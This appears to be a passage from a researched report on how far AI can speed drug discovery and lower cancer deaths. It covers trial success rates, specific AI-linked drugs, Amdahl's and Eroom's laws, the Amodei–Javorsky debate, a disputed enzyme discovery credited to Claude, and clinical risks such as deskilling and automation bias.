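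### What the phases add up to

A drug's overall chance of success is the product of its success rates in the three phases. The table starts from historical rates of 52% in phase I and 29% in phase II, both from The Business Times, and an assumed 55% approval rate for drugs entering phase III. Together, these give ordinary drugs about an 8% chance of success, which is the usual figure.

| Case | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III and approval | Overall |
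| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary drugs | 52% | 29% | 55% | 8% |
| IQVIA's phase I rate | 75% | 29% | 55% | 12% |
| BCG's phase I rate | 85% | 29% | 55% | 14% |
| BCG's phase I rate and 40% in phase II | 85% | 40% | 55% | 19% |
| Ordinary phase I, doubled phase II | 52% | 58% | 55% | 17% |

BCG concluded that AI would nearly double a drug's overall chance of reaching patients, from 5–10% to 9–18%, assuming that AI drugs pass phase III at the usual rate. About half of ordinary drugs already pass phase I, so even if every drug passed it, the number reaching patients would not quite double. Phase II has more room for improvement because most drugs fail it.

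PitchBook expects the share of drugs that win approval to rise from about 8% to 18%, close to the fourth case in the table. About half of that gain comes from the higher phase II rate, for which the evidence is weakest. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a board member at Anthropic, is more cautious. He hopes AI could raise the share from 8% to 12% within a decade, the same gain as in the table's IQVIA case.

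A rise in the success rate from 8% to 12% would yield 50% more drugs from the same number of trials, a large improvement for the industry. Death rates would not necessarily fall by the same proportion, because the additional drugs might treat rare cancers, extend life by only a few months, or duplicate existing treatments.

### Rentosertib, the clearest test

Rentosertib, Insilico's drug against TNIK, is the best test so far of whether AI can find a good target, because AI helped choose the target and design the molecule. Zuojun Xu, who leads the drug's phase III trial, says in Insilico Medicine (2026) that nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis.

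After a safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers, researchers in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses. Patients could stay on their existing drugs during the 12-week trial. It mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that the drug was well tolerated, with rare side effects including liver problems and diarrhoea.

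Patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98.4 ml of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20.3 ml, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. The approved drugs slow the loss of capacity but don't usually reverse it, so an average gain would be new.

However, each group had only about 18 patients, so two or three unusual results could shift the average noticeably. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years. Other drugs for pulmonary fibrosis have looked good at this stage and then failed. Pamrevlumab, for example, slowed the loss of lung capacity in phase II but not in phase III.

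Insilico gave the first phase III patient the drug in September 2026. The company plans to give 320 patients either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that 47 Chinese centres will take part and that the primary endpoint is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity. That is a surrogate for longer life, though it is widely used in this disease. Xu expects approval three to four years after the start of phase III if all goes well, which means 2029 or 2030.

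The American company Recursion has already had the kind of disappointment that rentosertib could still face. It uses machine learning to analyse images of huge numbers of cells and search for compounds that make diseased cells look healthy again. Its leading drug, REC-994, was meant to treat a condition in which malformed blood vessels in the brain can bleed. A phase II trial showed an early hint of benefit, but it did not last, and Recursion dropped the drug in 2025.

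Another Recursion drug, REC-4881, is still in development. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) reports positive early results in familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition in which people develop hundreds of growths in the bowel and, without treatment, almost always bowel cancer. Shrinking those growths might prevent cancer, though doctors would need long follow-up to show it. Recursion had earlier stopped developing the drug as a treatment for existing tumours with related mutations.

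### Zasocitinib and the problem of the label

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is much closer to approval. In two phase III trials, psoriasis improved by at least 90% in 61.3% and 51.9% of patients after 16 weeks, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). The figures were 4% to 5% on placebo and about 16% on apremilast, an older pill. In June 2026 zasocitinib also beat Sotyktu, an approved drug for the same target. More than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over two and a half times the share on Sotyktu. Its owner, the Japanese company Takeda, expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

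These are strong results from nearly 3,000 patients, and BioSpace's headline, *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*, credits AI. But AI did not find the drug's target, an enzyme called TYK2. Bristol Myers Squibb had already shown that blocking it with a drug could treat psoriasis. IntuitionLabs traces zasocitinib to work that began around 2016 at Nimbus and Schrödinger, which used physics-based software to calculate how tightly each version of a molecule would attach to the enzyme. Schrödinger combines these simulations, which came first, with machine learning.

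Schrödinger's chief executive, Ramy Farid, says that few people heard about this work "because we weren't calling it AI". He has an interest in claiming some of the credit now, but he is right that drug developers used computers to design molecules long before the current wave of AI companies. Some of what people now call an AI revolution is a continuation of that older work. Zasocitinib is good evidence that computation can help chemists improve a drug for a known target, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can find new targets.

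### What investors and drug companies expect

On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced that it had raised $5 billion, the largest private funding round ever in biotechnology. BioSpace's *Isomorphic Labs breaks biotech VC fundraising record with $5B series C* puts its total funding at $7.7 billion or more, although the company has never disclosed a drug in human trials. Investors reportedly valued it at $50 billion, more than Biogen is worth, though Biogen sells billions of dollars of medicines a year.

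Demis Hassabis, Isomorphic's chief executive, said in January that the first trials should begin by the end of 2026. NDTV's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion In Sequoia-Led Funding Round* reports that in November he would not give an updated date for the company's first cancer drug, though he said its submissions to regulators were on track. The company had more than 20 programmes under way, and he wants it eventually to produce "hundreds of drugs a year". Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports good laboratory results in cancer and immune disease, but outsiders have no trial data to judge them by.

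Sequoia, one of the lead investors, told NDTV it was confident because Isomorphic's models keep improving predictably as the company adds computing power and data. The models' predictions about molecules may well improve this way, but that is weaker evidence that they can predict which drugs will help patients.

Drug companies have been more careful with their money. Singh reports that in several partnerships announced in 2025 with values above $5 billion, upfront payments were only about 2% of the total. The rest depends on drugs succeeding in trials and then selling. The drug companies evidently think AI is worth trying, but they have left most of the risk with the AI companies.

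Vertex has described the most negative experience with AI of any large drug company. Its chairman, Jeff Leiden, said that about 50 AI companies had searched data on 10,000 of Vertex's compounds without producing a working drug. According to newmoney's *Θα θεραπεύσει η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη τον καρκίνο σε 10 χρόνια;*, he said that AI doesn't work on its own but is useful as a scientist's "co-pilot".

Leiden's remark is hard to weigh. If he meant that none of the 50 companies had produced an approved medicine, that would not be surprising, since most drug projects fail and the successful ones take many years. If he meant that none had found even a molecule worth testing in people, that would be much more damaging. He gave no details of the projects, and Vertex competes with some of the companies he criticised. His remark is fair evidence against claims that AI can discover drugs by itself, but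 it doesn't conflict with the evidence that AI helps chemists work faster.

### A cancer vaccine that depends on software

The most important cancer result of 2026 that involved some AI came from a melanoma vaccine made by Moderna and Merck. The vaccine treats people who already have cancer. After surgeons remove the tumour, Moderna reads the tumour's genetic code and looks for mutations that the patient's healthy cells lack. It then makes a vaccine from mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. This mRNA carries instructions for up to 34 of the tumour's altered protein fragments, called neoantigens, so that the patient's immune cells learn to attack any remaining cancer cells that have them.

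Business Today's *Merck, Moderna cancer vaccine clears Phase 3 milestone in melanoma* reports that the phase III trial enrolled 1,137 patients at high risk of their melanoma returning. All received Keytruda, an established immunotherapy drug, and two-thirds also received up to nine doses of the vaccine.

The vaccine reduced the risk of recurrence or death by 42%, according to KSL's *Merck/Moderna cancer vaccine cuts melanoma death or recurrence risk by 42%*. After two years, 82.2% of the patients who received it were alive and free of cancer, compared with 70% of those on Keytruda alone. That is about one more patient alive without a recurrence for every eight given the vaccine.

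The trial has not yet shown that patients live longer. In an earlier phase II trial, the benefit lasted five years and there was an encouraging trend in survival, according to BioSpace's *Moderna stock nearly doubles as Merck-partnered mRNA cancer vaccine meets Phase 3*. Regulators sometimes insist on survival data. In November 2026, the FDA rejected ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug, because its phase III trial had not shown longer survival, BioSpace reported. But the FDA has previously approved drugs for melanoma after surgery, including Keytruda, because they delayed recurrence. Moderna expects to launch the vaccine in 2027.

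Software has a real but limited part in this. A melanoma can carry hundreds or thousands of mutations, far more than fit into one vaccine, and the immune system will never notice most of them. An algorithm therefore ranks them, largely by predicting which altered protein fragments the patient's cells will display on their surface, where immune cells can detect them. Like molecule design, this task suits machine learning because laboratories can check such predictions, in this case by measuring whether a fragment attaches to the molecules that display it. The treatment would be impractical without software, because no expert could sort through the mutations of thousands of patients quickly enough.

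But the trial compared the vaccine with no vaccine, rather than with one whose mutations were chosen by a simpler method, so the result doesn't show how much Moderna's algorithm added. The vaccine also includes up to 34 fragments, so it may work even if most of them are poorly chosen. Its success depended just as much on cheap genetic sequencing, decades of mRNA research, and Keytruda, which stops tumours from switching off the immune attack.

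The vaccine's effect on the cancer death rate depends mainly on whether it works in other cancers. Melanoma causes fewer than 2% of American cancer deaths, so halving melanoma deaths would lower the total by less than 1%. The companies are already testing the vaccine in lung, bladder and kidney cancer, and Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, believes it will add to Keytruda's effect wherever that drug works. Some analysts are less hopeful because they had expected the best results in melanoma, which has many mutations and so gives the immune system more to recognise than most cancers do.

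### Whether regulators have approved an AI-designed drug

The Business Times counts about 175 AI-derived drug programmes that have entered human trials. None had won FDA approval by the end of November 2026, but this is less discouraging than it looks, because most entered trials too recently to have finished. If 8% eventually succeed, as ordinary drugs do, about 14 will reach the market.

Whether China has approved an AI-designed drug depends on what counts as AI-designed. In September its regulator conditionally approved mprosevir, a drug for mild to moderate COVID-19. Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* describes how scientists at Westlake University found it. They started with a library of 49 billion compounds, each carrying a DNA tag that identifies it. A laboratory screen reduced these to just over 100, and an AI model then cut the list to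 nine within days. Six of the nine worked well in tests. The team spent another two years improving the chosen molecule, again with help from AI.

AI clearly saved the team work, but the laboratory screen had already eliminated almost all of the 49 billion compounds, and the final molecule came from a search of existing compounds. The university's term, "AI-assisted", is fair. If any drug that AI helped to find counts as an AI drug, regulators have already approved one. If AI must have designed the molecule, mprosevir probably doesn't count, and zasocitinib might, depending on whether physics simulations qualify as AI. If AI must also have found the target, rentosertib is the leading candidate, and it is years from approval.

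No official body defines what counts as an AI-designed drug. The FDA's draft guidance on AI, issued in January 2025, leaves out early drug discovery because the agency judges whether a drug is safe and effective, not how its makers found it. Companies can therefore use the label largely as they like, and they have good reason to use it loosely while investors pay so much for it. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in early 2027, many journalists will probably call it the first AI-designed drug. The approval would be good news for people with psoriasis, but it wouldn't show whether AI can find the new targets that many cancer patients need.

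## What limits the speed from discovery to fewer deaths

A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to go from the first laboratory work to approval, and longer to have a visible effect on death rates. So far, AI has mainly shortened the early laboratory work. Most of the remaining time is spent on human trials, so how much sooner AI could lower cancer deaths depends largely on how much it can shorten those trials.

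### The path from an idea to a lower death rate

The table gives rough ranges for a successful drug.

| Stage | Typical time | What takes the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a target and finding a molecule | 3–5 years | Making and testing many molecules |
| Animal tests | 1–2 years | Watching for harm at different doses |
| Phase I | 1–2 years | Raising the dose step by step |
| Phase II | 2–3 years | Recruiting patients and waiting for a response |
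| Phase III | 2–4 years | Recruiting many more patients and waiting for relapses or deaths |
| Regulator's review | 6–12 months | Checking the data and the factory |
| Payment | Up to 2 years | Negotiating prices with insurers and governments |
| Uptake | Several years | Diagnosing patients and changing what doctors do |
| Fall in deaths | Months to decades | Depends on when the patients would have died |

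The first row starts only when researchers have a hypothesis about the disease, and developing one can take decades. In 1960, two researchers in Philadelphia noticed an abnormally small chromosome in the cells of people with chronic myeloid leukaemia. Scientists did not trace the disease to a faulty enzyme until the 1980s. Imatinib, the first drug to block that enzyme, entered trials in 1998 and worked so well that the FDA approved it in 2001, only three years later.

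Hepatitis C shows how slowly an approved cure can reach patients. The FDA approved the pill sofosbuvir in December 2013, and combinations of such drugs cure more than 90% of patients, usually within three months. But the manufacturer first charged $84,000 for a course in the United States, many insurers restricted access, and many infected people did not know they had the virus. The World Health Organization estimated that by 2022 only about one in five infected people had received the new drugs, and that hepatitis C still killed about 240,000 people a year.

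The last delay, between patients getting a drug and deaths falling, depends on how quickly the disease kills. Most people with advanced pancreatic cancer die within a year, so an effective drug could lower the death rate almost at once. A drug that prevents relapses after surgery for early breast cancer would save women who might otherwise have died at any time in the following 20 years, so its full effect on the death rate would take about that long to appear.

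### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as that part contributes to the total time. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes S times as fast:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a drug takes 12 years and AI makes 40% of the work, or 4.8 years, ten times as fast. That part shrinks to about half a year and the other 7.2 years stay the same, so the total falls to about 7.7 years. The overall speedup is 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6 times. If AI did its part instantly, the drug would still take 7.2 years, which is less than six months faster than with the tenfold speedup. Cutting a third from those 7.2 years would save 2.4 years.

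*Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025) reports that the drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the time needed to document clinical studies from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Saving ten weeks would shorten a 12-year process by only 1.6%.

AI can also make trials cheaper without making them shorter. In two phase III trials of an arthritis drug, two radiologists scored X-rays of each patient's spine. Chen, Ohlssen and colleagues (2025), in *The Framework That Survives Bad Models*, tested using the second radiologist only when the first disagreed with an AI system. This cut second readings from 100% of patients to about 60% and left the trials' conclusions unchanged. But the trials measured how much the spine had changed after two years, and faster reading cannot shorten those two years. The researchers work for Novartis, which makes the drug and would benefit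 from cheaper trials.

Amdahl's formula leaves out some of the ways AI could help most. It describes a job that is completed once, whereas most drug candidates fail. If AI doubled the usual 8% success rate, the same trials would yield twice as many drugs, though no single drug would reach patients sooner. Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated in 2016 that a small improvement in how well laboratory tests predict results in patients can be worth more than testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules.

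Companies could also test more candidates in parallel, although they would soon compete for patients, since only about 7% of American adults with cancer join a treatment trial. Some steps might disappear. In 2025 the FDA announced plans to replace some animal tests of antibody drugs with computer models and tests on human cells. If AI predicted side effects well enough to make animal tests unnecessary, drug development would be shorter by a year or more.

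### An estimate for biomedical research

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius et al., 2025) is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on these limits. It divides a research project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the results, and collects 20 usable figures, reported in 16 publications, for how much time AI or automation saved.

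Most ordinary uses of AI sped up work less than threefold, while highly automated systems did selected tasks more than 10 times as fast in the laboratory and more than 50 times as fast at a computer. From the smaller speedups, the researchers estimated that current AI could roughly double the speed of research as more scientists adopt it. From the larger ones, they estimated that future systems could make physical tasks 25 times as fast and cognitive tasks 100 times as fast.

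The second estimate is much weaker because it assumes AI could repeat across whole projects what it has done in selected demonstrations. In one demonstration, a system wrote encyclopaedia-style articles in eight minutes, compared with the 10 to 40 hours human editors reported. Some of the other figures come from companies describing their own products.

To estimate the effect on a whole project, Hebenstreit and colleagues added a term for biological processes that nothing can speed up, such as the growth of cells:

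Total time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration) + non-compressible time

Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months in the laboratory, including three months of waiting for biological processes. Current AI, by doubling the speed of everything except the waiting, would shorten the project to 19.5 months. At the future speeds, it would take 3.6 months, three of them waiting. The result depends heavily on how much of the laboratory time is waiting. If all 12 months were, as they might be in a study that follows animals for a year, the project would still take just over 12 months with the same future AI.

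The researchers also asked eight biomedical scientists whether the future speed-ups would apply to projects they had led, which had taken six years on average. All seven who answered about designing experiments thought the figure was too high, and seven of the eight thought the same for each of generating hypotheses and carrying out experiments. They were less sceptical about paperwork, and half found a hundredfold speed-up in writing papers plausible. All eight thought the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would limit progress at least moderately. One noted that drawing blood from 200 people simply takes a certain amount of time.

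Eight scientists are too few for a firm conclusion, and people may underrate tools that do not exist yet. The model also leaves out changes that could help a lot, such as replacing experiments with simulations. But it ends when the results are published, before most of the human trials in the table above have started, so a tenfold speed-up in research would not get treatments to patients ten times faster.

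### Eroom's law and the cost of new drugs

Laboratory work in drug development has already become much faster several times, with disappointing results. In 2012 Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling about 80-fold over 60 years. They called this Eroom's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards, because computer chips had improved just as steadily under Moore's law. The decline happened even as chemists learned to make hundreds of times as many molecules per year and DNA sequencing became vastly faster.

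Scannell and his colleagues suggested several causes. Each new drug has to be better than all the cheap older ones, so success gets harder as medicine improves. Regulators became stricter after disasters such as thalidomide. Companies spent freely when profits were high. They also came to rely on screening huge numbers of molecules against a single target, which may be worse than older methods at predicting whether a drug will help patients. That last cause is the most worrying, because companies could use AI to repeat the mistake faster.

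The law has not held at its old pace since 2010. In *Breaking Eroom's Law*, published in 2020, Michael Ringel, Scannell and two co-authors found that output per dollar had stopped falling around then and begun to rise. The FDA approved about 25 new drugs a year in the 2000s and has approved about 50 a year since 2018. But companies also spend much more. The consultancy Deloitte, which tracks the largest drug companies, put the average cost of developing a drug at about $1.2 billion in 2010 and $2.2 billion in 2024, a rise of roughly 30% after inflation. At the old pace, the cost would have nearly tripled. So the decline has slowed sharply or stopped, depending on the measure, but drugs remain expensive to develop.

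The improvement also says little about death rates. Many of the additional approvals are for rare diseases, for which companies can run smaller trials.

Roland reports that total development times lengthened in 2025 and matched the longest of the past decade. Trials took longer, largely because companies were slow to enrol patients, and the gaps between trials grew. Most of the drugs that finished trials in 2025 had left the laboratory before current AI existed, so these delays don't show what AI can do. But enrolment and the gaps between trials are part of the 7.2 years in the Amdahl example that faster laboratory work does not shorten.

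### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei accepts that experiments and trials take time, and his case is stronger than the investor video suggests. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argues that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are general tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He expects that if AI made such discoveries ten times as often, medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

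He gives several reasons for thinking that cleverness limits these discoveries more than time or money does. The same researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries also come years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. And most discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI systems could work on many at once. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs people or robots to run them, and invents new methods. An AI that only analysed existing data would do much less.

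His answer to the problem of slow trials is that they are slow mostly because today's drugs barely work. Standard statistics support him. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect on survival at the usual 5% threshold, a trial with two equal groups needs about

d = 31 / (ln HR)²

deaths, where HR, the hazard ratio, is the death rate on the drug divided by the death rate without it. If the drug cuts the death rate by 20%, researchers have to wait for about 630 deaths. If it cuts the rate by half, they need about 65, and if it cuts the rate by 80%, about 12. A trial of a very good drug can be a tenth the size of a trial of an ordinary one, or smaller still.

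This shortcut has limits. Even 65 deaths take years to occur among people with a slow-growing cancer. Testing safety also takes many patients. If a side effect kills one patient in 1,000, a trial has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Doctors accept such a risk when treating a deadly cancer, but not in a pill that healthy people take to prevent cancer.

CRISPR is a useful test of the claim that medicine "mostly follows" from the great discoveries. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could direct it to cut DNA at a chosen place. Regulators first approved a treatment based on it, for sickle cell disease, in late 2023. In the trial, 29 of 31 patients went at least a year without a severe pain crisis, an effect so large that the trial could be tiny, as Amodei would predict. Even so, approval came 11 years after the discovery. Researchers spent much of that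 time turning the tool into a treatment, which AI might speed up, but they spent some of it preparing each patient's cells and monitoring the results.

The 5 to 10 years in Amodei's timetable begin when "powerful AI" exists, which he thought could be as early as 2026. His definition, repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology*, includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Suppose such a system arrived at the end of 2026. If new treatments then took seven years to get from discovery to approval, only discoveries from the first three years could reach patients by the end of 2036. If they took about one year, as Amodei thinks possible for a drug that works very well, nearly all of the decade's discoveries could. His forecast therefore depends as much on short trials as on discoveries, and AI-discovered drugs have so far shown no clear advantage in phase II trials.

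### Javorsky's case that intelligence is not the bottleneck

In March 2026, the physician and scientist Emilia Javorsky published *AI vs Cancer*, a long reply to such forecasts. She thinks data, institutions and money hold cancer medicine back more than a lack of intelligence does. She told IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* that existing AI tools are already helping with earlier detection and better-run trials. But she objects to betting on a future superintelligence while spending too little on tools to measure biology and on large, high-quality datasets. Doctors mostly start measuring people when they fall ill, so there are often no records of how a cancer began for AI to analyse.

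She also blames incentives. Marcus, in *F Cancer*, quotes her example of tanespimycin, a cancer drug that was hard to make and had little time left on its patent, so further investment was difficult to justify financially. New antibiotics have a related problem, and a better molecule would not fix either one. Doctors should use new antibiotics sparingly to slow resistance, so their makers sell very little.

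Javorsky directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to build superintelligence, so her employer has a stake in the conclusion that medicine does not need superintelligence. Her argument, like Amodei's, has to be judged on its evidence.

Amodei and Javorsky disagree less about data than they appear to. Amodei also says that biologists lack good data, and most of the discoveries he wants AI to make are better ways to obtain it. If an AI system invented a cheap way to follow every cell in a tumour, it would ease the shortage of data that Javorsky describes. But someone would still have to build the instrument, persuade hospitals to use it and collect samples from thousands of people over several years. Javorsky's argument about incentives is stronger, because a company can abandon a drug that works.

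Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, agrees with most of her essay but thinks she underrates the need for better algorithms. Current language models learned mainly from human language, and he doubts that they can reason well enough about chemistry and biology. Drugs that look good in animals keep failing in people, partly because data is lacking and partly because nobody understands biology well enough to predict which ones will fail. Amodei hopes AI will supply that understanding.

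### What the COVID-19 vaccines show

The development of Covid-19 vaccines, the fastest drug development in modern history, supports part of each argument. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design within days. The first volunteer received the vaccine in March, the phase III trial began in July, and the FDA authorised it on 18 December, about 11 months after the genome was published.

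Amodei is right that a large effect made the trial quick. Of roughly 30,000 volunteers, 185 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group fell ill with COVID-19, so fewer than 200 cases gave a clear answer. He thinks regulators could reasonably have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months. That would have saved many lives, but they would have had far less evidence of safety before hundreds of millions of healthy people received the vaccines.

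However, the delays that disappeared were mostly the kind Javorsky writes about. Designing the vaccine took about 1% of the 11 months, so designing it faster would have saved almost no time. Governments paid billions of dollars in advance, companies ran trial phases partly in parallel and manufactured doses before they knew the results, and regulators reviewed data as it came in.

The earlier history also supports Amodei's view. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported in 2005 how to alter mRNA so that it provokes a weaker harmful immune reaction, but Karikó had struggled for years to get funding, and few scientists saw that the work was important. Other researchers had already learned from related viruses how to hold the spike protein, the vaccine's target, in the right shape. A system that identified such opportunities sooner could have saved years before the pandemic began.

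Cancer trials cannot go as fast as Covid vaccine trials did. Covid infections were so common in late 2020 that researchers knew within four months whether a vaccine worked. Moderna's melanoma vaccine uses the same mRNA technology. It entered phase III in 2023 but produced its main result only in 2026, because researchers had to recruit patients after surgery and then wait for some of the cancers to return.

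### The dispute over an enzyme discovery

Testing Amodei's claim that AI can multiply important discoveries requires knowing which discoveries AI made. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced what looked like a good example of an AI discovery. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes how Claude found an unusual enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

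Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a large DNA database for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own, worked for 21 hours. The agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One agent noticed repeated DNA sequences next to the gene for one such enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Scientists also first noticed CRISPR as a strange repeat in bacterial DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Amodei told the UN Security Council the finding was "preliminary" but might be a new gene-editing mechanism.

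Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his team had been studying the same systems for four years and had noticed the repeats more than a year earlier. The team had not published the work, but Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and a paper with Claude, and he suspects that Anthropic may have used them to train later models. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report syndicated in the Irish Times, says that journalists reviewed messages and other records that seem to show how extensively he had used Claude in the research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that he and others in the field already knew about the systems.

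Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that no established evidence links Mestre's unpublished work to the result. The article also reports that Anthropic claims only to have discovered the repeats beside the enzyme, and acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme.

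Both sides could be telling the truth, since Mestre's team may have found the repeats first and Claude may have found them again without help. Mestre says coincidences happen and he cannot be sure. Outsiders cannot check, because Anthropic did not publish its exact prompts and it had given the agents five example enzymes to start from. The best test would be to repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded his drafts, and publish the full record of what the agents did.

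Even if Claude worked independently, it is unclear how much time it saved. Anthropic says the search would have taken an expert weeks to months. But if Mestre is right about his dates, people had already made the discovery, and AI mainly made it public sooner. Credit is also hard to assign because he had relied on Claude for code and drafts for years. Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does. If it does become a gene-editing tool, it will be at the stage CRISPR had reached before 2012, with treatments still to be developed and tested in trials.

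### Which limits policy could loosen

Governments and hospitals can't shorten the time a trial must wait to see whether tumours return, but they control many of the other delays. Some of the largest are in starting trials and recruiting patients. Britain's government promised in 2025 to cut the time needed to set up a trial from more than 250 days to 150. Hebenstreit and colleagues collected figures showing that ethics reviews take an average of 50 to 138 days, although reviewers spend only part of that time working on any one application. Standard forms, shared approvals between hospitals and software that finds eligible patients could shorten these delays without lowering the standard of evidence. Public money could also pay for automated laboratories and large patient datasets that many research groups share, which is close to what both Javorsky and the Vienna researchers recommend.

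Even instant decisions by regulators would take less than a year off a 12-year process, because the FDA's standard review takes about ten months after it accepts an application. Requiring less evidence would save more time but carry more risk. Javorsky's proposals in *AI vs Cancer* include a lower bar for a drug's first approval, stricter trials afterwards and fast withdrawal if the drug fails them.

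The FDA already does something similar through accelerated approval, which often relies on surrogate endpoints such as tumour shrinkage. Ian Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that, of 46 cancer uses approved this way between 2013 and 2017, only 43% had shown clinical benefit in confirmatory trials after more than five years. Some patients therefore got good drugs years earlier, while others took drugs that may not have helped them. The proposal makes sense only if regulators enforce its second half, because doctors and patients find it hard to give up a drug they are already using.

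Governments can also change what companies earn. England's health service pays a fixed yearly fee for certain new antibiotics, however few patients need them. A similar payment could reward trials of promising cancer drugs whose patents are about to expire. When a treatment already works, the quickest gains may come from paying for it. After Louisiana agreed in 2019 to pay a capped yearly amount for as many hepatitis C pills as it needed, the number of people treated through its Medicaid programme and prisons rose sharply.

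## How AI used in care can harm patients

Hospitals can start using a new AI tool within months, while a new drug takes years to reach patients, so some of the harm from medical AI may come before most of the benefit. Software can miss a disease or raise a false alarm, as doctors do, but it can also change how doctors and patients behave. The best-documented failures have partial remedies, but hospitals often lack the data to tell whether they need them.

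### Loss of skill

A doctor who relies on software may become worse at working without it. That matters when the software breaks down or the doctor moves to a hospital that doesn't have it. It also matters while the software is running, because the doctor is supposed to catch its mistakes.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen as the doctor inspects the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. It compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell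 from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The study had no comparison group of clinics that never used AI, so it can't prove that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, so the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones. The clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the colon.

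Lost skill was probably not the whole explanation, because doctors in the same study also found adenomas in fewer patients when the software was on (25.3%) than before AI arrived. A change in the patients could have lowered the rate both with and without the software. Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude that some trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the missed growths were probably mostly the less dangerous ones.

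*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a separate Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, but afterwards they did about as well as at the start, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

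Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the Polish result may reflect a temporary lapse of attention. Nobody has tested a remedy, but clinics could regularly measure each doctor's detection rate without AI. They could also give the software mainly to less experienced doctors, the only group it helped in Norway.

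### Following wrong advice

Even doctors who keep their skills may not use them when a computer has already given an answer. Psychologists call this automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested it by asking 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

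*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) reports that radiologists gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, but that when it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the very experienced. The review describes similar results in chest X-rays, where clinicians followed bad advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable, so a warning label is unlikely to be enough to prevent these errors.

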